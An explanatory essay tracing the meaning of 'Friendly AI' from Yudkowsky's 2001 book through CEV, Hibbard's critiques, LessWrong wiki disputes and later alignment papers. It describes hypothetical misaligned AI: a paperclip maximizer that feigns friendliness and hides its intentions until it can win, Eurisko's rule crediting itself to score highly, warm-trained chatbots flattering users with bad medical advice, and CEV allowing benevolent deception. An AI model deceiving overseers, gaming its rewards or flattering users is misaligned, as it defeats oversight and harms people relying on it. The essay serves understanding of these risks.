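The institute's later texts kept the main idea but dropped most of the poetic language. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) defined Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They specified motivations because they thought designers might be able to guarantee what an AI tries to do, but not whether it succeeds. They gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, where inspection could not show that it would beat Garry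 Kasparov but might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

They also explained why the motivations should not simply copy today's moral opinions. An AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might do what we would have told it to do if we had its knowledge, speed of thought and ability to reflect on itself. In the same year, Tarleton (2010) put the proposal more plainly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. Designers should build a system that discovers what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have, instead of programming an ethical theory into it.

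CEV did not become the official meaning of the term. The Singularity Institute's *FAI FAQ draft* defines a Friendly AI as one that "benefits humanity" and lists CEV separately, as part of the institute's own approach to designing one. A 2011 paper by Yudkowsky similarly described the problem as making sure that a self-improving AI "realizes a positive outcome". When Friendliness is defined this way, CEV is a theory of what would benefit humanity.

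Volunteers revised the definition on LessWrong's public wiki. An early version of the entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* described an AI with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". In a later version, the capital letter referred to AIs that "protect humans and humane values", which an editor then shortened to AIs that "promote humane values". By the last substantial update, in 2014, a Friendly AI was a superintelligence, "i.e., a really powerful optimization process", that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones.

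Dropping "protect humans" from the definition changed the reason a Friendly AI would keep people alive, but probably not the practical effect. It would now do so because humane values call for it, which they presumably do very strongly. The scope also narrowed. The 2001 definition covered any AI able to make plans in the real world, while the 2014 entry excluded AIs of roughly human ability and left their safety to "machine ethics". It also excluded systems whose effects depend on how people use them, such as a machine that might only answer questions. An AI that was still dangerous but becoming Friendly was "Proto-Friendly".

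Writers did not always distinguish "human" from "humane". LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, another wiki entry, writes "human / humane values" as if the two were interchangeable, and attributes high Kolmogorov complexity to them, meaning that even the shortest computer program able to specify them would be long. That could be truer of the values people have than of the ones they would choose. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that extrapolation might make values simpler. A person who could choose her own preferences might not keep a craving for ice cream that evolution and culture had given her.

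### Refusals that look unfriendly

An AI that acts on what people would want will sometimes refuse what they ask for. If Fred orders it to kill Steve and it refuses, Fred may well call it unfriendly. Almost everyone else would disagree with him, so this case is only a weak objection to the definition. The definition is harder to defend if most living people object to what the AI does.

Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Many would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to give up slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He thought it "guaranteed" that something in our own future will horrify us in the same way, however good that future is. A successful AI would then look partly unFriendly by the intuitive test of 2001.

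People would also be horrified if the extrapolation had gone wrong, so their reaction can't show whether it has. Yudkowsky offered two safeguards. One was to make the AI more willing to prevent things than to promote them. If our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. He weakened this safeguard in the same paper because he decided that such rules might make the starting procedure too hard to improve.

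The other was a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the AI off before the final decision, but they could not keep adjusting it until they liked the result. But a present-day human might find both moral progress and disaster shocking, and the judge would have to tell them apart. Yudkowsky admitted that the arrangement would be difficult to set up safely.

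He did not want the AI to argue its case either. He feared that if it debated with people or showed them its reasoning, they would ask it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". Nobody would have to agree with it, since he gave it no moral authority. But his definition allows for an AI that refuses a request without explanation, which would seem unfriendly to most people.

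Yudkowsky thought human helpers should treat a friend's "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" as final, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. He did not extend this rule to superintelligent machines. He thought that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it would be little different from shooting him. This exception is reasonable only if the machine extrapolates much better than a friend could, and the person whose request it refused would have no easy way to check this.

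Christian Rovner, a participant in the discussion, worried that a majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them. If he wrote down ten such rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also prefers people's idealized wishes to their present ones, but sets limits of honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish can override. It gives the example of an idealized humanity that approves of some benevolent deception. An AI following CEV would then deceive people and still be Friendly in the 2004 sense.

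### Hibbard's critique of December 2005

Hibbard doubted that the procedure would produce a result. He pointed out that an AI can predict only a range of possible futures, and there may be no single collective wish that holds across all of them. He found it hard to imagine the prediction converging, however powerful the machine, since even the laws of physics are not settled.

Yudkowsky had already dealt with part of this in his paper. His plan required only coarse predictions, such as 99% confidence that 78% to 82% of people would agree with some proposition. He thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilization. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic even for that, he thought the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Hibbard's next point, which is harder to answer, is that a project that shuts itself down safely does nothing to prevent other people from building a superintelligence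 by another method.

He also argued that extrapolation belongs to the theory of intelligence and isn't specific to Friendliness, because any intelligent system predicts the future in order to serve its values. If CEV didn't confuse the two, he thought, it would resemble his own proposal to base an AI's values on human happiness. But CEV also requires choosing which version of a person to consult, and skill at prediction isn't enough to settle that. A perfect predictor could describe Fred with less hatred or with more, and would still need a reason to consult one rather than the other. Yudkowsky chose the Fred with less hatred because Fred wishes he hated less.

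Hibbard also noticed an apparent inconsistency. Yudkowsky made fun of AIs that would mistake tiny smiley faces for happy people, yet he wrote as if his own system could tell when humanity was screaming. This is a fair request for detail, because the paper does not explain how an AI would locate a volition in a brain. It works less well as a defense of Hibbard's proposal, because an AI may know that a picture is not a person and still have a goal that counts them equally.

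Hibbard also objected to a "final" state of the human future. He preferred that people and the machine keep interacting, rather than have a collective wish computed in advance. The complaint has some basis, since Yudkowsky had written of "final dynamics" and of setting the AI irrevocably in motion. But Yudkowsky had also wanted the procedure to be replaceable and to leave undecided questions open, and he hoped that people would eventually outgrow it and vote directly.

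### Whether humanity wants anything coherent

Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, later voiced the worry about convergence himself. In April 2012 he published the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, an exchange with Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University. Wang objected that Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems. Muehlhauser agreed that "Friendly AI may be incoherent and impossible," but added that difficult problems often look impossible until a few insights show that people were asking the wrong question. He still thought that learning human values and extrapolating them was the most promising approach he knew of. Wang doubted that people could agree on an AI's goals, since they rarely reach consensus on anything.

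*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (ChrisHallquist, 2012) asked how the idea of Friendly AI could be incoherent if it simply meant an AI whose actions benefit humanity. Muehlhauser replied with a hypothetical case in which a superintelligence can benefit humanity only through something like CEV, and nobody ever manages to make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. He suspected that how to extrapolate the "coherent convergence" of those values was a wrong question.

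Both of them had a point. People can recognize many benefits without a complete theory of value, and a cure for malaria is a benefit on almost any view. But a superintelligence that reshapes the world also has to settle questions on which people disagree, and "what humanity would want" may have no answer there. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2004, when he wrote that humanity might not want anything coherent. He was willing to try perhaps three reasonable definitions of "want", but not to force an answer.

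The case for optimism is that many disagreements depend on mistaken beliefs. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If neither exists and both men learn this, their desires may move closer together. Muehlhauser and Helm also suggested that people's choices are inconsistent because several systems in the brain compete to make them. One of these, which plans ahead, might contain a consistent set of preferences that people would endorse on reflection.

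That would help with contradictions within one person, but not necessarily with conflicts between people. On such conflicts, Muehlhauser and Helm discussed Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They argued that the theorem is a severe problem only if preferences are only rankings, and that the brain also records their strength. But somebody would still have to decide how to compare the strength of Johnny's preference with that of Abir's. Muehlhauser and Helm listed the degree of convergence as an open question.

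Some recent writers have stopped relying on convergence. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) cites CEV as an example of the assumption that there is a single coherent set of human values to discover, and proposes asking "How can we live together?" instead. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. These works give reasons to doubt convergence but do not prove that extrapolated values diverge, since nobody has been able to carry out the extrapolation.

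*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a unique, unchanging target, and proposes judging an AI against a stated target that people can in principle test. Someone has to choose that target, whereas Yudkowsky designed CEV so that the programmers would not make that choice.

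## The capital F and the abbreviations FAI and UFAI

Yudkowsky wrote "Friendly" for the technical property and "friendly" for the everyday one, and many people on SL4 and LessWrong followed him. The capital stayed in use while the definition of Friendliness kept changing. It marks the word as having a special meaning, but readers have to look elsewhere for that meaning.

### From Eurisko to an explicit rule

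In 2001 Yudkowsky used both spellings in one sentence without explaining the difference. The sentence is about Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted mostly of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which rewrote others. One of the first rules it created soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team discovered that the rule scored so well because it listed itself among the discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

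Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had taken a real though tiny risk by switching Eurisko on, since nobody had ever built such a system and it might conceivably have improved itself to superintelligence. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took the remote chance of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to write a paper about it. As far as he knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk. If the program had become superintelligent, he wrote, only luck could have made it "friendly, much less Friendly".

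"Much less" puts the two words on a single scale. A friendly Eurisko would have treated people decently, and a Friendly one would have met a higher standard of the same general kind. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky gives the everyday word priority over the technical one. He describes a "truly perfect Friendly AI" that would make the "commonsense-friendly decision" if its programmers' definition of Friendliness was wrong.

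In a 31 August 2006 draft of his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2006) proposed "Friendly AI" as the name for the knowledge needed to build "a nice AI". He added that it could also mean the product, "an AI created with specified motivations". He capitalized the term in both senses "to avoid confusion with the intuitive sense of 'friendly'".

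The chapter also uses the small f deliberately. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who assemble an intelligent program without understanding how its parts work together. They believe it will be "friendly" but have no detailed idea of what they mean by that. He says that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly, whereas mistakenly believing that an AI will be friendly is an obvious path to catastrophe. Lower case suits these researchers because they have only the everyday idea. Later he criticizes people who declare "Friendly (or friendly) AI" impossible in theory. He needs both spellings there because such people would be ruling out AI that is friendly in either the technical or the everyday sense.

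Still, the capital does not define the term. Read literally, "an AI created with specified motivations" would include an AI carefully designed with paperclips as its only goal. Only the surrounding discussion makes clear that the motivations have to be good.

In 2001, Yudkowsky also tried a more drastic convention than the capital F, referring to AIs as "ve", "ver" and "vis". He thought "he" or "she" would imply mental machinery that an AI would not have, and he found "it" too ambiguous in long sentences. He apologized for annoying his readers, and by the 2006 draft he had gone back to "it", though the capital F remained in use.

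The 2006 draft also gives a reason to doubt how much any such device can achieve. It describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. But when they answered questions about stories involving God, or retold them, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group, given the same stories with a superintelligent computer called "Uncomp" in God's role, also treated it as humanlike, although significantly less so. The subjects' sincere beliefs did not control what they pictured. Someone may likewise know that "Friendly" is a technical term and still picture a machine with a warm smile.

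### What counts as an unFriendly AI

An AI that lacks Friendliness is an unFriendly AI, or UFAI (some writers prefer uFAI). The glossary of the 2001 book calls an AI unFriendly if it "is not designed using Friendly AI design principles", or if it has undergone a "catastrophic failure of Friendliness". In the glossary's more intuitive version, an unFriendly AI roughly as capable as a human starts shooting people, and a far more capable one exterminates humanity and takes us apart for spare atoms.

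Taken literally, the condition about design classifies every AI whose builders had not heard of the principles as unFriendly, including Eurisko, which never hurt anyone. Yudkowsky called a lucky outcome "unplanned Friendliness", so by his own definitions a machine could be Friendly in its behavior and unFriendly in its design. His later definition avoids this problem by referring to what the AI aims at.

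A machine could dismantle people for their atoms without having any feelings about them. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It ranks its plans by the number of paperclips it expects each to produce, and gives human lives no weight. People are made of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving a person alive means fewer paperclips. A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps three or four ordinary clips, and even that small gain would be reason enough for the machine to kill someone.

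In 2016 Yudkowsky summarized the argument in four claims to the economist Bryan Caplan, who reproduced them on his blog. A paperclip maximizer would also try to improve itself, perfect its technology and gain control of resources, because all of these lead to more paperclips. They would help with almost any other large goal too, so AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things. Yudkowsky calls this "instrumental convergence". The machine would also try to persuade its programmers that it was "actually quite friendly", and to hide its real thoughts until it was almost certain of winning. The lowercase f in "friendly" is correct because the machine would be imitating the everyday quality.

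Natural selection is a familiar process that does harm without malice. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2006 draft that it "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone".

Several of Caplan's readers doubted that indifference would be so dangerous. One suggested that an AI could get far more matter and energy from elsewhere in the universe than from human bodies. Another quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another. Schmidhuber observed that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, apart from the few that get into our homes. A reader named Mark Bahner replied that ants do useful ecological work for us, whereas an advanced AI might not need people for anything and might see them as its only threat on Earth.

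Richer resources elsewhere would offer little protection from an AI that is a true maximizer. It might start with the asteroids, but it could still turn the Earth into paperclips afterwards, and would leave it alone only if taking it used up more resources than it yielded. The objection that an AI could find better resources elsewhere is stronger when the AI's goal is limited. An AI built to make a thousand paperclips might well stop before it had any use for us, though it might still remove people who could interfere. Indifference is therefore deadly when a very powerful AI has a goal that can always absorb more resources, or one that people might get in the way of.

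### The wiki dispute of 2009

On 30 October 2009, Zack M. Davis, an editor of LessWrong's wiki, suggested always writing "unFriendly AI" with a capital F because Friendliness was a technical term, distinct from ordinary human friendliness. The argument that followed is on the article's discussion page, *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence* (2009). Davis also wanted to merge the articles on FAI and uFAI because one idea is the negation of the other.

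An editor named Wedrifid agreed that the capitalization should be consistent, but thought the choice was between "Unfriendly" and "unFriendly". Vladimir Nesov opposed the merger. He thought the FAI article should explain what it means and takes to make an AI Friendly, and the other should explain why arbitrary AIs are dangerous. He also disliked the capital in the middle of the word. He wrote that distinguishing "Friendliness" from the dictionary word was already unusual enough, and that adding "funny capitalization" seemed a little too much.

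Davis pointed out that Yudkowsky seemed to use "unFriendly" consistently and proposed asking him. Nesov answered that this was not "an actual problem worth caring about", because there could be no strong reason for either spelling. Davis thought it did matter, but admitted to being perhaps unusually sensitive about such things.

On 2 November the editor Wedrifid wrote that using lower-case "unfriendly" for the technical term conveys an error "of the kind that could well leave humanity extinct". Wedrifid grouped it with the thinking that leads to molecular smiley face disasters, in which an AI fills the world with tiny smiles because its designers mistook smiling for happiness. With "UnFriendly", the reader at least knows that the writer means any superintelligence that falls short of a strict standard.

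Wedrifid was right that it is a mistake to believe only hostile machines are dangerous. Somebody who believes this will check a new AI for hostility, find none in a paperclip maximizer, and judge it safe. But a person can hold this belief and still spell "unFriendly" correctly, so the lower-case spelling is at most a symptom of it. Nesov underestimated how much the spelling matters to newcomers, who may have no other hint that the word is a technical term.

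The question was never firmly settled on that page. On 10 November Davis reported that he had mentioned it to Yudkowsky at a recent meetup. As Davis remembered the conversation, Yudkowsky favored a capital F but said that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would decide if people still disagreed. Davis chose to use "unFriendly" for the time being, and "UnFriendly" at the beginning of a sentence. By 2014, however, the article on LessWrong used "Unfriendly AI" in its text. Yudkowsky was less consistent than Davis believed. The 2001 book has a section headed "FAI Relative to Unfriendly AI", and he used that spelling again in his list for Caplan.

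### Where the capital disappears

Listeners can't hear the capital F in "Friendly AI", so a speaker who uses the phrase has to explain it or say "F-A-I" instead, which at least sounds like a technical term.

The capital also doesn't distinguish the technical term from the everyday word at the start of a sentence, where any word is capitalized. Davis's spelling has an advantage here, because "UnFriendly" still has a distinctive capital F, while "Friendly" looks the same in both senses. This is probably the best argument for the odd internal capital, though nobody used it in the dispute.

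Titles have a similar problem. In the title of Hibbard's 2003 "Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", "Friendly" would have a capital in any case. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute.) But his email announcing the critique had the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", with a small f, even though he was writing to SL4 and meant the technical property. Newspapers usually print common nouns in lower case, so a copy editor who did not know the convention would reasonably remove the capital as a mistake.

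General reference works often dropped the capital F too. An archived version of Wikipedia's article begins with "A friendly artificial intelligence (also friendly AI or FAI)", which keeps the abbreviation but not the capital that distinguishes the technical term from the everyday word. The article also quotes the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which refers to designing "a Friendly AI" and in the next sentence explains "friendliness" as "a desire not to harm humans".

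The textbook's paraphrase correctly excludes a paperclip maximizer, which has no desire to harm humans but also no desire *not* to harm them. A quick reader could easily miss that difference. The paraphrase also leaves out the requirement that the AI benefit people, which a machine that harmed nobody and did nothing would fail to meet. And "desire" suggests that the machine has feelings, whereas the 2001 definition was about what it does.

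Capitalization could not have prevented every misunderstanding. In 2003, when Wikipedia editors were discussing whether to rename an article, one of them took "friendliness theory" to be about being friendly toward an AI. Who is supposed to be friendly to whom is unclear from the noun, and writing it as "Friendliness Theory" would not have made this clearer.

### Cases that are neither Friendly nor unFriendly

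An early version of the wiki article read, "Any AGI that is not friendly is said to be Unfriendly." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do. The sentence has a small f in "friendly" but a capital U in "Unfriendly". Read literally, it means that any AGI without the everyday quality of friendliness is Unfriendly in the technical sense.

That version required a positive effect on humanity, so an AGI that did nothing would, oddly, count as Unfriendly. One editor briefly tried to cover such cases by adding that an Unfriendly AI might be dangerous or merely no fun and no threat. By 2014 the article had dropped the two-way division and listed several kinds of AGI that fitted neither term.

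In *Friendly AI*, a later entry on the LessWrong site, Yudkowsky defines a Friendly AI as an advanced AI that its makers have successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values. An "UnFriendly AI", he writes, is one "specifically not targeting humane objectives", such as a paperclip maximizer. He notes that some things are neither, and gives as examples a rock and a genie (an AI that carries out the orders it receives) that considers only short-term objectives.

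"Specifically not targeting" humane objectives must mean more than lacking them, since a rock lacks them too. The sensible reading is that an unFriendly AI has its own objectives, pursues them on a large scale, and leaves humane values out. This brings the technical term closer to ordinary English, where "unkind" also means more than lacking kindness, so a cruel remark is unkind but a rock is neither kind nor unkind.

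The differences show up when the two definitions meet particular cases:

| Case | Everyday word | Early wiki article | Yudkowsky's later entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence that serves humane values and never speaks to anyone | Hardly friendly | Friendly | Friendly |
| A machine that hates people and hunts them | Unfriendly | Unfriendly | UnFriendly |
| A paperclip maximizer with good manners | Friendly, at first | Unfriendly | UnFriendly |
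| A genie that considers only short-term objectives | Depends on its manner | Friendly or Unfriendly, depending on its effects | Neither |
| An AGI that sits idle | Neither | Unfriendly | Probably neither |
| A rock | Neither | Not covered, since it is not an AGI | Neither |

An AI classed as "neither" can still be dangerous. A short-term genie could do enormous damage if its owner gave it the wrong orders, and the later entry classes it as "neither" only because of what the genie itself pursues. The 2014 LessWrong article had a similar difficulty in defining an Unfriendly AI as one that "optimizes for extremely harmful outcomes". A paperclip maximizer optimizes for paperclips, and the extreme harm it causes is not part of its goal, so the definition needed a further sentence to explain that such an AI might destroy humans merely as a side effect.

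### Caplan and the "un-nice" machine

Caplan's exchange with Yudkowsky in March 2016 shows how the everyday sense could return even when both people knew that the term was technical. Yudkowsky asked which of his four claims about Unfriendly AI Caplan denied. In brief, they were these:

- Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not "automatically nice".
- An AI does not have to hate you to hurt you, as with the paperclip maximizer.
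- AIs might gain abilities very rapidly, or become far more capable than people, or both.
- Together, these points make Unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

Caplan accepted the paperclip argument and the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected the third claim, at least in spirit, because he thought Robin Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky about sudden takeoff. He also rejected the conclusion, because he thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry when no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He thought Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice".

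He found that premise plausible only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose. That prospect scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He was even a little less worried about a world in which AIs had a greater role, given the part human error and passion have played in nuclear politics.

Caplan had just agreed that a machine could kill people without hating them, and the word "nice" came from Yudkowsky's own list, so it would be unfair to say that he had simply mistaken unFriendliness for malice. But his reason for accepting the stronger premise fits malice much better than indifference. If an AI becomes dangerous whenever its designers fail to give it the right goals, a dangerous one can be built without any government wanting it. A reader called John made this point in the comments, saying that Caplan's agreement with the second claim seemed to imply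 that people could easily make a dangerously un-nice AI by accident. Another reader, roystgnr, remarked that every large computer program has had bugs. Programmers fix them by switching the machine off and restoring a backup, but nobody can do that with the universe.

Yudkowsky replied on 30 March. He asked why Caplan was not worried and gave him three possible answers, without objecting to the word "un-nice". Caplan might think that a paperclip maximizer would not be un-nice enough to be dangerous even if it were smarter than us. He might think it harmless at about human intelligence and not expect it to become much smarter. Or he might think that such un-nice AIs were improbable unless governments made them deliberately.

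Yudkowsky dealt well with a misleading word by using the paperclip maximizer as his measure of un-niceness. This gave the word an example that didn't involve hatred, and Caplan would have to say which step in the argument failed. His answer would probably have depended on how fast and how far AI could advance, which was their main disagreement. The word's everyday associations persisted, though. One reader who accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous still referred to the "monolithic evil paper clipper".

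### The jargon that grew out of FAI

People who discussed these ideas every week soon wanted shorter ways to refer to them. Four examples show how the vocabulary developed:

- FoF, for "failure of Friendliness", is a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to do something unFriendly. The 2001 book uses it in headings such as "FoF: Non-malicious Mistake". The AI does not become unFriendly itself unless the failure is catastrophic.
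- "FAI-complete" follows the pattern of "NP-complete", a computer scientist's term for a class of especially hard problems. An FAI-complete task is one that nobody could do safely without solving Friendly AI as well. Granting people's wishes with unlimited power would be an example.
- "Proto-Friendly", the wiki's word for a dangerous AI that is becoming Friendly, was useful because either of the plain labels would ignore the change.
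- An OPFAI is an "open problem in Friendly AI". According to the wiki, people must solve it to build a Friendly AI, but plausibly not to build a superintelligence with random values.

The last of these separated research that would help specifically with Friendliness from research that would bring any superintelligence closer, including a disastrous one. One problem on the wiki's list was Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an astronomically large payoff dominates all of an agent's decisions. Another came from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that makes it difficult for a reasoning system to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. This is a problem for an AI that tries to rewrite itself while making sure that the new version will reason correctly. A third, naturalized induction, was how an AI should learn about a world that it is physically part of.

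The institute also hoped to attract people. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), someone suggested to Yudkowsky that he had two aims, to do useful things and to attract the right community. "I guess so", he answered. He said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe, because the project would need to have cared about safety from the start. A shared vocabulary suits such a community because its members can leave much unexplained.

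Readers needed a lot of background to understand the capitalized term and its abbreviations. For example, Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* states that "The desired case of FOOM is a Friendly AI", where "FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself to superintelligence extremely fast. Yudkowsky goes on to say that the AI must never change itself in a way that might alter its values, and that this guarantee should hold through a billion successive modifications. He also warns against giving it a collection of whatever the programmers consider good ideas, such as libertarianism or making people happy. He refers readers to several series of blog posts and to his paper on CEV. Someone who had read all this could recover most of it from the term "Friendly AI", but other readers would learn only that he hoped for a nice AI.

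In November 2009 Nesov, one of the wiki's editors, complained that its article on Friendly AI was "quite opaque" and assumed too much knowledge. He thought it should work as a first introduction, so that people could link to it when they used the term. Some of the institute's other phrases were even less clear to outsiders. In 2001, for example, it hoped to one day employ a "Friendship Evangelist", who would help other AI projects with the goals of their machines.

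The jargon also caused trouble among insiders. In 2012 ChrisHallquist asked LessWrong users to "taboo" the term, meaning to stop using it for a while and say what they meant instead. He had noticed that the institute's public introduction described an AI whose actions benefit humanity, while the 2008 chapter described one with specified motivations. People could write "Friendly" with a capital F for both without realizing they were making different claims.

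The word also spread to people with no stake in the theory. On 29 October 2001, four months after the book appeared, *Friendliness* (Kazlev, 2001) adapted the book's glossary for Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction setting. It described a Friendly AI as a "device" that does what you ask as long as nobody else gets hurt. It also widened Friendliness to include whatever "a human or other Modosophont" (any creature of roughly human intelligence) would view as benevolent. The adaptation kept everyday synonyms such as "nice, rather than malicious" but left out the engineering.

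Few researchers in 2026 would choose the term for new work. Recent papers that discuss Yudkowsky's ideas have "alignment" in their titles instead, such as *Positive Alignment* and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. "Friendly AI" now appears mainly in encyclopedia entries and in conversations about the older texts. Yudkowsky himself calls it an old term. He adds that people who still use it often have in mind an AI that acts largely on its own authority and can judge the large-scale consequences of its actions, because he originally envisioned that kind of AI.

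## Why a pleasant or flattering AI need not be Friendly

Someone who takes "Friendly" in its most common everyday sense will expect a machine that is chummy, charming or eager to please. But according to the Alignment Forum's entry, a Friendly AI need not be personable or fun to be with. It matters more for safety that an AI can be pleasant and still harm people.

### Four answers to one question

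Coughing does not stop a heart attack, though a persistent rumor says that it does. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about a study of chatbots, reports that most models call the idea a hoax. A model trained to sound warm might instead call coughing "an interesting response". Suppose that someone with chest pain asks four chatbots whether to try it:

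| | Good for the person | Bad for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant manner | Sympathizes, explains that coughing won't help, and urges the person to call an ambulance | Sympathizes, praises the idea, and encourages the person to keep coughing |
| Unpleasant manner | Answers "No. Call an ambulance." and adds nothing | Sneers at the question and tells the person to cough and stop fussing |

The person's survival depends on whether the answer is good (the column), not on how pleasant it is (the row). A pleasant bad answer is probably more dangerous than a rude bad one, because a frightened person is more likely to trust it.

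Friendliness in the technical sense requires an AI to benefit people reliably, so neither one good answer nor a pleasant manner is enough. A chatbot can be pleasant and still give bad advice, and a far more powerful AI, such as a paperclip maximizer, could be polite without benefiting people.

### Hibbard's loving machines

An AI might also aim to make people look pleased, whether or not its own manner is pleasant. Bill Hibbard, who later criticized the Singularity Institute's definitions, proposed something close to this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), which appeared in the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots would not protect people, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligence would look for loopholes as a lawyer would. Instead, he wanted machines to have an innate emotion, "unconditional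 love for all humans", by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper.

He thought designers could build this in stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this ability into more complex machines, where people's happiness would reinforce a behavior and their unhappiness would discourage it. These machines would also learn to predict how happy people would be, and the predictions would reinforce behavior.

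Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that would raise the average. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because she values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also wanted the machines to value measures of people's quality of life, such as health and wealth.

Hibbard even considered whether the machines should want our company. A machine that did might force itself on people who preferred to be alone, so he thought designers might instead have it value people wanting its company. Such a machine would try to be good company, so friendliness in the everyday sense would be part of its design.

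### The smiley-face argument

In 2003 Yudkowsky answered a version of this proposal with his example of tiny manufactured mannequins. In a 2006 draft chapter, he used Hibbard's article as an example of technical failure and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

The chapter supported this with a story about the US Army. Yudkowsky told it more fully in his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, where he admitted that it may not be true. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photos without a mistake, but when the Pentagon tried it on other photos, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned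 to recognize the weather.

Hibbard wrote to Yudkowsky on 5 June 2006 to complain that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He thought that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do, and tiny pictures would not fool them. He added that he had already replaced the idea in a 2004 paper, in which the machine would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned.

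Yudkowsky replied the next day that the army story illustrated a general problem with learning from examples. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so its trainers never get to mark that outcome as wrong. Once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles will outweigh their frowns. He also rejected the idea that a clever AI would notice the mistake and return the code for correction, because "the AI *is* the code".

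In a later message, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling human, just as any computer can check whether two image files are identical. But whether it classifies both as smiles depends on the rule it has learned, and the training examples do not determine that rule.

His 2008 post gives the example of a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 dots, which can take 2^65,536 different forms. A rule for recognizing smiles has to classify every one of them as a smile or not, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2^65,536. A hundred labeled photos settle the answer for a hundred pictures, and the learner's own way of generalizing determines the rest.

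Hibbard answered on 15 June that people face the same difficulty and still agree on most classifications, which is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. He added that there is a very clear human consensus that a tiny smiley face is not a human.

He no longer defended hard-wired recognition, although he wasn't sure it would inevitably fail. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article. He also listed conditions for a fairer test of his newer ideas, such as having the machine count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people.

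In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

### What each side showed

There is no real contradiction, because an AI can know that a picture is not a person and still have a goal that counts both. But Yudkowsky's numbers show only that many rules fit the examples, not how often a good learner would settle on a disastrous one. Children also learn from a limited number of examples, and they mostly come to agree on what a smile is. Yudkowsky could reply that children have human brains, which dispose them to generalize in similar ways, and that an AI might not generalize as they do. That is a reason to worry about the AI, but it does not prove that the AI would go wrong.

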